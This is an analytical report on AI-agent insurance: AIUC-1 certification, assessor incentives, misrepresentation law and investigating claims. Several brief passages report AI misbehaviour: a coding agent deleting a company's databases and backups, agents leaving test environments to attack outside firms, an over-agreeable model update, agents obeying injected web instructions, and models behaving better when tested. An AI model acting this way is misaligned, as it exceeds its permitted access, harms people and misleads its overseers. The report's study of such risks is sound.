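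The supply of experts also limits how strict the rules can be. People who understand the most capable models have often worked for a developer, or may hope to. Making them wait a long time before auditing a former employer would prevent some conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude some of the people best able to notice a weak test. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

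For ordinary business policies, re-checks may be the cheapest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Suppose a lenient pass earns a laboratory $5,000 in repeat business, but the laboratory loses $100,000 if a carrier discovers it and stops accepting its reports. Leniency becomes unprofitable once the carrier discovers more than one lenient pass in 20. If a re-test exposes a poor system 90% of the time, the carrier has to re-test about 5.6% of the systems that pass. At $5,000 per re-test, that averages about $280 a policy.

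The travel company could then keep choosing and paying its own laboratory, as long as the laboratory did not know which of its reports the carrier would check. The carrier would need the same version of the agent and enough access to test it again. It would also need to accept enough reports from each laboratory for the threat to matter. A small carrier that accepts three a year has little leverage, unless carriers act together or somebody else oversees the laboratories, as several legal proposals for licensed verifiers would require.

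## When the insurer also sets the standard or runs the test

An insurer that distrusts the laboratories its applicants hire can run the tests itself or work with a managing general agent that does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines more roles than most sellers of AI insurance. It writes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, accredits the auditors who check companies against it, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, and arranges insurance for companies that pass. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

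This arrangement gives the underwriter detailed test results that the premium alone could not pay for. A $10,000 premium pays for very little testing, but a company may pay much more for a certificate that it can also show to its customers.

### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The requirements have 130 controls beneath them, half of them mandatory, according to Limebear in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds a certificate. Which requirements apply depends on what the agent can do. For example, an agent that writes code has to meet some that a voice agent does not.

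AIUC's *Response to Consultation* describes who does what. AIUC filed it in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes the preparatory steps and says most companies finish in four to eight weeks. The table applies the process to the travel company.

| Step | Who does it | What happens |
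|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The travel company, with AIUC | They decide which agent, tools and settings to assess |
| Gap assessment | AIUC | Its staff compare the company's policies and safeguards with the standard |
| Fixing the gaps | The travel company, with AIUC's help | The company adds, for example, a missing daily cap on refunds |
| Technical tests | AIUC | Its testers try to obtain improper refunds, private data and false answers |
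| Audit of controls | An outside auditor that AIUC has accredited | The auditor checks settings, logs and documents |
| Certificate | AIUC | AIUC reviews the material and issues a certificate for 12 months |
| Retests | AIUC | Its testers repeat the technical tests every quarter |
| Insurance | AIUC and a carrier | The company may buy cover, and the carrier pays the claims |

Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC says it makes that decision itself. AIUC's account is the better source.

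Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company seeking certification decides what counts as one and which to certify. The travel company could certify a chatbot that only answers questions and leave out the agent that pays refunds. AIUC offered the Financial Stability Board a definition in July, but that would not stop a company from submitting only its safest agent.

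AIUC's filing uses an unauthorized refund to illustrate the controls. The company would show that its software restricts which payment tools the agent can use, limits the number or value of transactions, and records every use. An independent tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so the travel company could probably dismiss its two reviewers and still qualify. That may be reasonable if the payment software enforces a low limit, but an underwriter who assumed that certified agents have human reviewers could be wrong.

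AIUC's help with fixing gaps creates a separate problem. If its staff advise the travel company to install a particular reply filter, they later have to judge whether the filter works. International rules for certifying management systems forbid certifiers from consulting for the companies they certify, largely for this reason.

The outside auditor provides some protection. Schellman was the first accredited firm, and BSI, the British standards body, now offers the service too, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. But the company chooses its auditor from AIUC's list, and the auditor depends on AIUC to stay on it. Sensiba, which AIUC has provisionally accredited, also certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its accreditation for that work comes from ANAB, a separate body.

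Quarterly retests are much better than a single yearly test for a system that changes every few months, but an agent that handles 2 million conversations a year will still handle about 500,000 between tests. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, notes in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that AIUC has published no procedure for fixing problems after a failed retest. A carrier should find out whether it would hear about a failure, and how soon. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

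### Invented answers under three frameworks

Companies often hold or follow other AI frameworks, and an underwriter may have to compare them. Suppose the travel company's agent wrongly tells a customer that a second suitcase travels free.

AIUC-1 has three requirements that directly address invented answers. The company must have safeguards against them, such as fact-checking or citing sources. Expert third parties must test for them at least every three months. The company must also have a plan, with named staff, for invented answers that cost customers substantial sums. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to the controls, lists the quarterly test as mandatory for agents that produce text or speech.

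ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organization, so the travel company would have to assess the risks of its AI, choose controls and monitor them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditor first spends a day or two on documents and meetings, then returns some weeks later to examine whether the company manages its risks effectively. An auditor could confirm that the company checks its agent for false answers without asking the agent about suitcases.

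The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance, and nobody certifies companies against it. Limebear writes that it was not built for risks such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. That is a fair criticism of the original 2023 framework, but NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI discusses prompt injection. The supplement also covers invented answers, which it calls "confabulation", and suggests checking the sources a system cites.

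| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One agent | The organization's management of AI | Whatever the user applies it to |
| Who tests for false answers | AIUC, every quarter | The company or whoever it hires | The company or whoever it hires |
| Highest error rate allowed | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Result | Certificate and test report | Certificate | No certificate |

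AIUC-1 is the most useful of the three for pricing, because somebody outside the company tests the agent. But its text gives no pass mark for invented answers. AIUC may apply one when it grades the tests, but two certified agents could still have very different error rates. According to Limebear, the tests produce pass and fail rates for each category of risk. The underwriter needs those rates, and the number of tests behind them, more than the certificate.

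Some requirements are also easier to meet than others. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy controls in the safety and society groups. The warning is right about society, where companies may "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. It seems to overstate the problem for safety, where three requirements in the July 2026 release call for outside tests every quarter.

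### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its customers use more than three million voice agents on its platform for support, sales and scheduling. ElevenLabs says its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories for the certification, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment".

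ElevenLabs does not say how many tests its agents failed. The 5,835 tests covered 14 categories, an average of about 417 per category. Even if the agents failed none, the upper bound on the failure rate in a typical category would be about 0.7%, assuming the tests were independent. They probably weren't, because AIUC's scenarios include many versions of the same attack, according to Mindgard. The tests were also deliberate attacks, so neither the total nor the bound gives the rate of errors in ordinary calls.

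It is also unclear how much the tests show about a particular customer's agent. ElevenLabs says agents on its platform start up to 75% of the way towards their own certificate, which implies that at least a quarter of the work depends on the customer. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its agent in four weeks, and setting up the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not show whether a specific use is properly configured.

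ElevenLabs also contributes to the standard's requirements for voice agents. AIUC added many voice controls in January 2026, the month before ElevenLabs announced its certificate. A standard-setter needs advice from people who build the systems, so this is not evidence of favouritism. But a company that helps write a test has a better chance of passing it, and an underwriter should take that into account when comparing ElevenLabs with a rival.

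There is little public information about the cover. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that gives a customer incorrect information. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, describes the policy as covering data leaks and financial loss from hallucinations. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* adds that it applies to agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. None of these accounts gives the limit, the deductible or the exclusions.

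They do not name the carrier either. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the notes to a podcast with an AIUC founder, mentions insurance through Lloyd's of London. Mindgard writes that Beazley "has been named" as a carrier that works with AIUC, but does not say who named it. This does not establish that Beazley insures ElevenLabs, so the carrier that would pay a claim is not publicly known. Kvist says that leading insurers are confident enough in certification to offer cover, but outsiders cannot judge how confident they are without knowing how much those insurers have agreed to pay.

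### The conflict of interest and AIUC's reply

Zeltser reports that the security researcher Zack Korman has argued that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more when more companies adopt its standard, pass its tests, renew their certificates and buy its insurance. Zeltser compares this to bond rating agencies, which became more generous after issuers began to pay them.

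AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses at certified companies would directly cost AIUC money. The argument has some force, because a laboratory that only sells certificates loses at most its reputation when a certified agent causes a claim. AIUC should be stricter than such a laboratory if claims reduce its income, though how much stricter depends on its contract with the carrier.

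AIUC is a managing general agent, so the carrier bears most or all of the loss. According to Mindgard, such an agent usually earns a commission on each premium, and sometimes a further "contingent" commission if the carrier's results are good. AIUC has not published its terms, but an example with invented figures shows how such a contract works.

Suppose a policy costs $100,000 a year. The managing general agent earns a 15% commission, or $15,000. It also receives 20% of whatever the carrier has left after paying that commission and the claims. Finally, it makes a profit of $30,000 a year from the certificate. If the expected claims are c, its total expected profit from passing the applicant is

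30,000 + 15,000 + 0.2 × (85,000 − c) dollars.

This stays positive until c reaches $310,000. So if a bad agent has expected claims of $150,000, the managing general agent would make a profit of $32,000 while the carrier would lose $52,000.

| Who issues the certificate | Passing the applicant is profitable until expected claims reach |
|---|---|
| A carrier that runs its own tests | $130,000 |
| A managing general agent on these terms | $310,000 |
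| A laboratory that sells no insurance | No limit |

In the table, all three earn the same $30,000 profit from the certificate, and reputation and other costs are left out. The managing general agent has a stronger incentive than the laboratory but a much weaker one than the carrier. Most of the gap with the carrier comes from the managing general agent's small share of the loss. The certificate profit widens the gap, because without that profit the managing general agent would stop at $160,000.

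The incentive can also disappear when the carrier most needs it. A contingent commission normally cannot fall below zero, so if the carrier is already losing money on the whole group of policies, the managing general agent receives no contingent commission and another bad policy costs the agent nothing.

A carrier's stronger threat is to end the contract. A managing general agent without a carrier has no insurance to sell, and AIUC's certificates would be worth less to customers if no insurer accepted them. This is probably the best argument for trusting AIUC, but it holds only if the carrier notices the problem in time.

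### When claims would reveal a lax certificate

By December 2026 the ElevenLabs policy was less than ten months old. Suppose AIUC had sold 30 policies on the day of the announcement, each with a 1% yearly chance of a claim if certification was strict and a 3% chance if it was lax. After ten months, the chance of no claims would be 78% under strict certification and 47% under lax certification, so the carrier could learn very little from a clean record about which it had. It would also have to wait longer for lawsuits, because a customer may sue years after the agent's mistake.

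AIUC can benefit from growth well before claims arrive. In September, Neely (2026) wrote in *AIUC $40m* that the company had raised another $40 million. The investment gives AIUC a lot to lose if its certificates prove unreliable, but it does not pay claims, and a fast-growing company may raise more in the meantime.

Low policy limits weaken the reply further. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reported in 2025 that AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million. Neely describes AIUC's pitch as being that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. The largest policy would cover only a quarter of that loss, and the remaining $150 million would not affect AIUC's commission.

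Some harm would not lead to an insurance claim. Mindgard notes that a company may buy the certificate without the insurance. If only one certified company in five buys cover, failures at the other four produce no claims against AIUC's carrier. AIUC also has little financial reason to test thoroughly for losses that its policies exclude, although its customers may assume that the certificate covers those losses.

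Insurance therefore gives AIUC some incentive to be strict, but the public evidence is far from enough to show that the incentive is strong enough. A carrier could strengthen it by making AIUC pay a share of each claim or by withholding part of its commission for several years. The carrier could also re-test a sample of certified agents to check whether AIUC is strict enough, without waiting for lawsuits.

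AIUC acknowledged in its filing that it has "a commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance". It also recommended that buyers be free to use equivalent methods and that assessors disclose their conflicts, findings and limitations. If AIUC followed this advice in full, it would publish how it earns commission, how many agents fail its tests, and what happens when a certified agent fails a retest.

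### Armilla's narrower combination

Armilla also combines testing with insurance, but it has not built its business around a public standard with its own accredited auditors. It assesses a system mainly to decide whether it can be insured and at what price, so it is under less pressure to give customers a pass they can advertise.

Armilla's carriers, Chaucer and Axis Capital, are known, which also makes it easier to see whose money is at stake. Munich Re's aiSure goes further, because the insurer that examines the system pays the claims. The commission problem still applies to Armilla, which is also a managing general agent. Unlike AIUC's approach, Armilla's may have no outside auditor who examines the same agent and could object.

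An AIUC-1 certificate could help the travel company win corporate customers even if it never makes a claim. If the company only wants insurance against the agent performing worse than expected, a narrower assessment may be enough. AgentInsured's *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (2026) counted at least twelve carriers or programmes with meaningful AI liability cover in April, so an applicant that fails AIUC's tests can apply to another.

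### AIUC's part in the advice that insurers receive

AIUC also helps shape what insurers think they should demand. Four of the 37 authors of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 blueprint for AI insurance, work at AIUC, including Kvist and the lead author, Cristian Trout. The blueprint recommends that reinsurers encourage carriers to recognise certain standards, possibly as a minimum requirement for cover, and that governments recognise effective private standards when they buy AI. AIUC sells certificates against such a standard and would gain if reinsurers or governments followed the advice.

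The blueprint's other authors include people from Stanford, RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic and several insurers. Their participation makes it more credible than a company brochure, but less credible than the long author list suggests, because the blueprint states that only Trout necessarily endorses every claim.

Four of the authors work at AVERI, a nonprofit research institute that promotes independent audits of advanced AI. Miles Brundage of AVERI was also the lead author of the proposal for AI Assurance Levels, to which people from AIUC contributed. AIUC has reportedly donated to AVERI. The two documents are therefore not entirely separate support for more auditing, although a donation does not make AVERI's arguments wrong.

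### Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent

Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as proof that insurers can organise the testing of a new technology. In 1893 an electrical inspector named William Merrill came to Chicago to examine the wiring at the World's Fair, where electric light was a fire hazard. The next year, with money from fire insurers' associations, he opened a small laboratory to test electrical materials. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, later sponsored it.

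The insurers paid for UL because fire losses came out of their own capital and one laboratory could serve them all. UL wrote standards, tested products and let manufacturers put its label on those that passed. Its inspectors also visited factories to check that later products matched the tested sample, much as AIUC's retests are supposed to catch changes in an AI agent.

By the early 1920s, the laboratory's funding had shifted to fees from manufacturers, who wanted the label because insurers and building inspectors looked for it. UL remained a nonprofit for most of the century. In 2012 it moved its testing business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, which sold shares to the public in 2024.

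AIUC's supporters can fairly draw two points from this history. Insurers created a respected standard without waiting for a government to order it. The standard also survived when manufacturers began paying for the tests, so payment by the tested company does not always ruin a test.

A critic can answer that UL never sold insurance and earned no commission on policies, whereas AIUC combines the roles that UL kept separate. Insurers who relied on UL's label could also check it against their own fire claims. UL's survival is also weak evidence of how much harm its testing prevented, because electrical fires depended on wiring codes, better materials and building inspections as well.

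Electrical products were also easier to test honestly. A second laboratory could overload the same type of switch and see whether it caught fire, whereas an AI system might detect that it is being tested and behave better. Today the US workplace-safety regulator recognises several competing laboratories, many of which test products against standards that UL wrote. AIUC could similarly separate testing from standard-setting by publishing its pass marks and letting laboratories that it does not accredit run the tests. It could still write the standard and sell insurance.

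## How a policy holds the buyer to what was claimed

Even with a good laboratory, a carrier has to trust what the travel company says in its application about which agent the laboratory tested, who reviews large refunds and whether an earlier test went badly. The insurance contract gives these statements legal force, so the carrier may be able to refuse a claim or cancel the policy if one is false. Its remedy depends on how the statement entered the contract.

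| Form | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | "We tested the agent before launch" | If the statement was false and important enough, the carrier can cancel the policy from its start or, in the UK, sometimes pay less |
| Warranty | "An employee approves every refund above $500" | The carrier owes nothing for some or all losses while the promise is broken |
| Condition | "The company will keep its logs for two years" | The carrier may refuse the affected claim, depending on the wording |
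| Exclusion | "No cover for losses while the reply filter is off" | The carrier refuses that loss, and the rest of the policy continues |

US lawyers call cancelling a policy from its start rescission, and British lawyers call it avoidance.

Section 3105 of New York's insurance law, in the New York State Senate's *Representations by the insured* (2014), defines a representation as a statement of "past or present fact" that the applicant makes to obtain the policy. If the travel company says it will retest its agent in March, that is a promise about the future, not a representation, so a carrier that wants to enforce it should write it into the policy as a warranty or condition.

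English law used to require a business to comply exactly with every warranty in its policy, even those that had nothing to do with the risk, and one breach ended the insurer's liability for good. Insurers could also turn every answer on a form into a warranty by declaring the answers the "basis of the contract". According to the official notes to the UK's *Insurance Act 2015*, the Act abolished this device for business policies, though insurers can still write specific warranties. A breach now suspends the cover until the business puts it right.

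Suppose the travel company warrants that an employee approves large refunds, but nobody does so for two weeks in June. Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, the carrier would not have to pay for a $40,000 refund that the agent wrongly made in those weeks. It would probably still have to pay if the agent defamed a hotel in the same period, because the company could show that the missing review had not increased the risk of that loss. Cover for refunds would return when the reviews did. (The parties can agree on stricter terms than these if the wording is clear enough.)

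New York also limits warranties, which it defines as terms that make cover depend on a fact that tends to reduce the risk (Counsel Stack, *Warranty defined; effect of breach*). A breach defeats a claim only if it materially increases the risk of a covered loss.

### False statements under US and UK law

In most US states, an applicant for business insurance mainly has to answer the insurer's questions truthfully. In the UK, the *Insurance Act 2015* goes further and requires a business to make a "fair presentation of the risk". The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt a prudent insurer to ask further questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision about whether to offer cover and on what terms.

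This could make it much riskier to shop for a lenient assessor. If the travel company hired three laboratories and submitted only the one passing result, the two failures would almost certainly be material. A UK insurer could complain that the company had left them out even if its form had not asked about other tests. A US insurer should ask explicitly for the results of any other tests.

The UK duty also covers what a reasonable search would have revealed, including information held by people outside the company. An executive who did not know about the marketing department's chatbot could therefore still put the company in breach.

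The remedies differ most when the applicant made an honest mistake. In the UK, if the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, it can reduce the claim in proportion:

payment = claim × premium charged / premium the insurer would have charged.

Under Schedule 1 to the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer can avoid the policy and keep the premium if the buyer's breach was deliberate or reckless. For any other breach, the insurer can avoid the policy if it would have refused cover altogether, but it must return the premium.

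US states generally have no such sliding scale, and they disagree about when a false answer is serious enough for the insurer to rescind the policy. In *Arch Specialty Insurance Company v Kam Cheung Construction, Inc*, a New York appeal court held that it was enough if the insurer would have charged a higher premium. The Illinois General Assembly's statute *Misrepresentations and false warranties* requires that the false answer was intended to deceive, or that it materially affected either the insurer's acceptance of the risk or the hazard. In a car insurance case summarised by Midpage, an Illinois appeal court decided that a $477 increase in the premium did not meet that test on its own.

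Suppose the travel company mistakenly says that it retests its agent after every update. It pays $10,000 for a policy that would have cost $15,000 if the insurer had known the truth, and later files a claim for $300,000.

| Law | What the carrier pays |
|---|---|
| New York | Nothing |
| Illinois | Nothing if it can show that the missing retests materially increased the risk, and otherwise $300,000 |
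| UK | $200,000 |

The UK result best matches the price of the risk. The American rule gives applicants a stronger reason to be careful, but it can punish a small error by a company that acted in good faith. The Illinois Supreme Court has held that even an innocent misrepresentation can void a policy, according to Clausen Miller's *Misrepresentation, Rescission Rights And An Innocent Insured*.

In Illinois, a false statement can defeat a policy only if it appears in the policy, an attachment to it or the written application. If the travel company's broker emails a false test report separately, the carrier may be unable to rescind the policy over it. The carrier should therefore attach the report to the application or have the company repeat the main results on the form.

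### Travelers v. International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022. Its chief executive signed the application and a separate form about multifactor authentication. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Using Multi-Factor Authentication as a Prerequisite to Cyber Liability Coverage*, the chief executive stated in that form that ICS would require a second proof of identity for web email, remote access, and administrative access to its servers, backups and network equipment.

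The $1 million policy began on April 4. In May, criminals broke into a server and infected it with ransomware. Travelers alleged that its investigation had found multifactor authentication only on the firewall. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reported that ICS had also disclosed a December 2020 attack, in which hackers used an administrator's username and password, and had said that it improved its security afterwards. That history made the answer about administrative access especially important.

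Travelers refunded the premium and sued on July 6, saying it would never have issued the policy had it known the truth. Seven weeks later, ICS agreed to let the court declare the policy void from the start. Insurance Journal reported that the agreement ruled out cover for "any person or entity", so anyone with a claim against ICS over the attack could not be paid from the policy either.

The case is a weak precedent. The parties agreed on the result, so no court weighed the evidence, and *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS* describes the case as limited to its facts. UK law would probably have led to the same outcome if Travelers had proved that it would have refused cover. If Travelers would instead have covered ICS at double the premium, UK law would have required it to pay half the claim, unless ICS's misstatement was deliberate or reckless.

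The form was useful to Travelers because it named the places where ICS had to use the safeguard, so investigators could compare each answer with the settings on a machine. A carrier could make an AI application just as easy to check by asking for the date of the last test, the version of the agent, the number of conversations and failures, and who graded them. These questions are also fairer to honest applicants than a yes-or-no question, because they don't have to guess how much testing counts as a "yes".

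The chief executive may be the wrong person to answer them. Bortnick and Meer note that executives may not fully understand technical questions, and they see an emerging consensus that technology and security chiefs should answer instead. At the travel company, that would be whoever runs the agent.

A buyer can lose its cover over a false answer that did not cause the loss. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully* explains that the answer must be material to the risk the insurer accepted, but not necessarily to the claim. The travel company could therefore lose its cover for a data leak because it had exaggerated how often it tested refunds.

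The carrier's remedy is much weaker when the company is honest but the assessor was lenient. The travel company can truthfully write "our agent passed this laboratory's test" even if the test was useless, but if it writes "our agent makes an error in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations", it vouches for the figure itself. Companies will prefer the first wording, so the threat of rescission encourages applicants to report test results accurately but does not improve the tests.

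The threat of losing cover may not even stop companies from lying. In the earlier example, a careless travel company saved $10,000 a year by passing as careful, and its expected yearly loss was $15,000. If the carrier would detect the lie after a loss with probability d, lying costs the company an average of 15,000 × d dollars a year in lost cover, so the company still saves money unless the carrier would catch the lie more than two-thirds of the time. To do that, the carrier would need good records of what the agent was like when the company applied.

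### When the agent changes after the policy begins

A developer's update can change the travel company's agent overnight, while a server's security settings can stay the same for a year. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an update in April 2025 that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively agreeable. OpenAI thought the cause might have been a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. A refund agent running on such a model might start approving requests it had refused the week before.

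A statement about the agent can be true when the company signs it and wrong a month later. The UK duty of fair presentation applies before the contract begins and again when the parties vary it, but not to every change in between. The carrier can ask again at renewal, and mistakes there also have consequences. In September 2025, a federal court in Illinois allowed an insurer to rescind a policy because the customer had not mentioned a tax audit when renewing, according to Insurance Law Alert's *Insurer Entitled To Rescission Of Policy Based On Material Misrepresentations* (2025). If the travel company copies last year's answers into its renewal application, they may no longer describe the agent accurately.

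Some cyber insurers have tried to make the buyer's original answers binding throughout the policy. Inside Privacy's *Cyber Insurer Seeks to Void Data Breach Coverage* reported that when Columbia Casualty disputed a claim by Cottage Health, it relied partly on an exclusion for failing "to continuously implement" the safeguards in the application. Such an exclusion could work for a promise to keep the reply filter on, but it would work badly for a statement about which model the agent uses, because the developer may withdraw that model before the policy ends.

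A carrier could instead match each term to the kind of change:

| Change | Possible term |
|---|---|
| New wording for the agent's greeting | The company records the change |
| Developer updates the foundation model | The company retests within seven days |
| Agent gains access to customers' loyalty points | The company gives notice and tests the new tool before launch |
| Refund limit rises from $500 to $5,000 | The carrier must agree beforehand |
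| Reply filter fails | The deductible rises until the company restores it |

Retesting after a change can be more efficient than retesting on fixed dates. Suppose the model is updated at random times, once every 60 days on average. With a test every 90 days, like the quarterly tests for AIUC-1, the agent would run an untested version about 48% of the time. Retesting seven days after an update would reduce that to about 10%, but would require about 5.4 tests a year instead of four. At $5,000 a test, the extra cost is about $7,000 a year. That is reasonable for the larger version of the travel company, with its premium of $162,500, but the company with a $10,000 premium could not afford either schedule. The smaller company might instead run a short automated test after each update and a full test once a year.

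The policy should also give each test result an expiry date, and the result should lapse sooner if the model changes. Ending all cover when the model changes would be harsh, because the developer might have changed it without warning. A higher deductible until the model is retested would protect the insurer without leaving the buyer uninsured.

Trout and colleagues also recommend auditing in two rounds, with time between them to fix problems. Companies that fix the problems would keep their terms, while the others would face a higher premium or lose the chance to renew. This gives companies a reason to report failed tests rather than stop testing, as they might if any failure ended their cover.

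### Telemetry during the policy

A carrier cannot enforce a retesting term if it never learns that the model has changed. Trout and colleagues suggest getting the information from cloud companies and model developers, which already hold much of it. These companies could report which model version the travel company uses, whether its content filter is on, how often the agent makes payments, and whether it stops for human approval when it should. Summaries of the agent's conversations could show that a booking assistant has started giving financial advice.

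Most of this does not require anyone to read customers' messages, which answers part of the privacy objection. The developer could send the carrier a weekly count of refunds and an alert if the filter goes off. Sharing full transcripts would intrude much more, since they contain travel plans, family details and perhaps medical needs. The travel company could keep the transcripts and release them only after a claim, with unrelated customers' details removed.

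The cost of storage is a weaker objection to keeping logs for an agent like this one. If each of its 2 million yearly conversations takes up 50 kilobytes, including tool records, a year of logs takes up 100 gigabytes and costs a few dollars a month to store. Protecting the logs, controlling access and removing personal data cost far more. Old logs also give hackers more to steal and plaintiffs more to use in court. Trout and colleagues point out that companies already bury the results of investigations for fear of creating evidence of negligence.

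Insurers may have their own reason to hesitate about collecting telemetry. Under the UK Act, a business does not have to disclose what its insurer already knows or ought to know, including information the insurer holds and its underwriter can readily consult. If the insurer's dashboard had shown the filter off for months and the insurer renewed the policy anyway, it could hardly complain that the company failed to mention this, so an insurer that collects telemetry needs staff to review it.

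### Investigating a claim

Suppose the travel company's accountants find on a Monday that the agent paid 600 improper refunds of $450 over the weekend, a total of $270,000. Each refund was below the $500 limit. The company must first stop the agent without destroying the evidence. Cyber insurers offer a 24-hour hotline and a panel of approved specialists, and Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to do the same, with engineers who can isolate an agent or restore an earlier version.

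The carrier's claims adjuster then has to establish what happened and whether the policy covers it, and would need several kinds of logs to do so. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines a log as any record generated by using the system, including the model's inputs and outputs, what its tools returned, and details such as times and error codes.

| Record | Who probably has it | Question it can answer |
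|---|---|---|
| Conversations and the agent's standing instructions | Travel company | Did a customer trick the agent, or did its instructions push it towards refunds? |
| Documents the agent looked up | Travel company | Did it read an outdated refund policy? |
| Payment requests and replies | Travel company and payment provider | Did the agent pay twice because a confirmation failed? |
| Model version and settings | Travel company and developer | Did an update arrive on Friday? |
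| History of changes to filters and limits | Travel company | Was the agent still the one described in the application? |

The travel company keeps its transcripts for 30 days, which would probably be enough for these refunds but not for a customer who sues a year later. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that a company may have to keep logs long after it retires an agent, because the harm may not appear until then. Even good logs can miss the cause. Trout and colleagues point out that the agent may have read malicious instructions on someone else's web page, which has since changed or disappeared.

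Investigators can send the same requests to the foundation model alone, without the travel company's instructions, documents and tools, to see whether the fault is in the model or in the company's system. They can also check what the agent retrieved from the company's files, whether the company trained the model further on inaccurate data, and whether the company's instructions put inappropriate pressure on the model.

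One rerun proves little because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose investigators run the weekend's typical request 200 times with the correct refund policy. The model alone approves an improper refund four times (2%), while the travel company's full system approves 80 (40%). If the company's additions prevented none of the model's own mistakes, they account for (40 − 2) / 40, or 95%, of the errors. If the model alone had approved 60 (30%), the additions would account for only 25%, and the model would be the main source of error. Investigators can make this comparison only if the developer still offers the version of the model that was running that weekend.

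Finding the faulty step in a longer task is harder. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that an agent can fail silently where ordinary software would stop with an error message, and that even the most capable models are poor at finding the step responsible. An early mistake may do no visible damage until dozens of steps later. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls tracing such records by hand "prohibitively expensive" and prone to inconsistency. A $30,000 investigation might make sense for a $270,000 claim, but not for a single refund. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to justify the full procedure, but want the records to exist for those that do.

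The question of fault matters most if the policy excludes losses caused by the upstream model. Some insurers may want this exclusion to limit their losses when one model fails for many customers at once. A US insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies. Without logs it cannot show that the model caused the refunds, so it may have to pay for the losses it meant to exclude. The travel company, which holds most of the logs, would then gain from having deleted them. An insurer that writes such an exclusion should therefore make keeping the logs a condition of cover.

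The upstream exclusion would also push the travel company to contradict itself. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects businesses to blame the developer when an agent causes harm, and developers to reply that the customer configured it badly. To be covered, the travel company would have to tell its insurer that its own configuration was at fault, while telling the developer that the model was. A shared investigation would make it harder to argue both.

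### The redrafting of cyber policies in 2026

Cyber policies raise a related problem, because most are written for losses caused by a security event, such as an intrusion. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a software company's live databases and their backups using access it already had. Salangsang (2026) points out in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that without an attacker, there may be nothing to trigger the cover. Over the summer, several developers disclosed that their agents had left test environments and attacked outside companies without direct human instruction.

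By late August, MSIG, QBE, Beazley and other insurers were reviewing their wording, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). They had to decide whether an autonomous agent fits their definition of an attacker and who is liable for what it does. The answer may depend on who files the claim. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, that company has suffered a fairly conventional intrusion, even if no person ordered it. But the company running the agent may have given it all the access it used.

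Most insurers were clarifying existing cover instead of adding exclusions. QBE treats AI as a "risk amplifier", so an AI-related event that leads to an ordinary cyber incident remains covered. But some insurers were discussing exclusions for failures that affect many organisations at once. Some may also decide that a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed is not a cyber event, which could leave the travel company's weekend refunds uncovered.

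In November, Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI, said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her business benefits if buyers and insurers worry about such exclusions, but her claim does not necessarily conflict with the August reports. Salangsang describes cyber insurers adding explicit AI cover while general and management liability insurers exclude it. He also warns that the added cover may be small, with a $5 million cyber programme paying only $500,000 for an AI claim.

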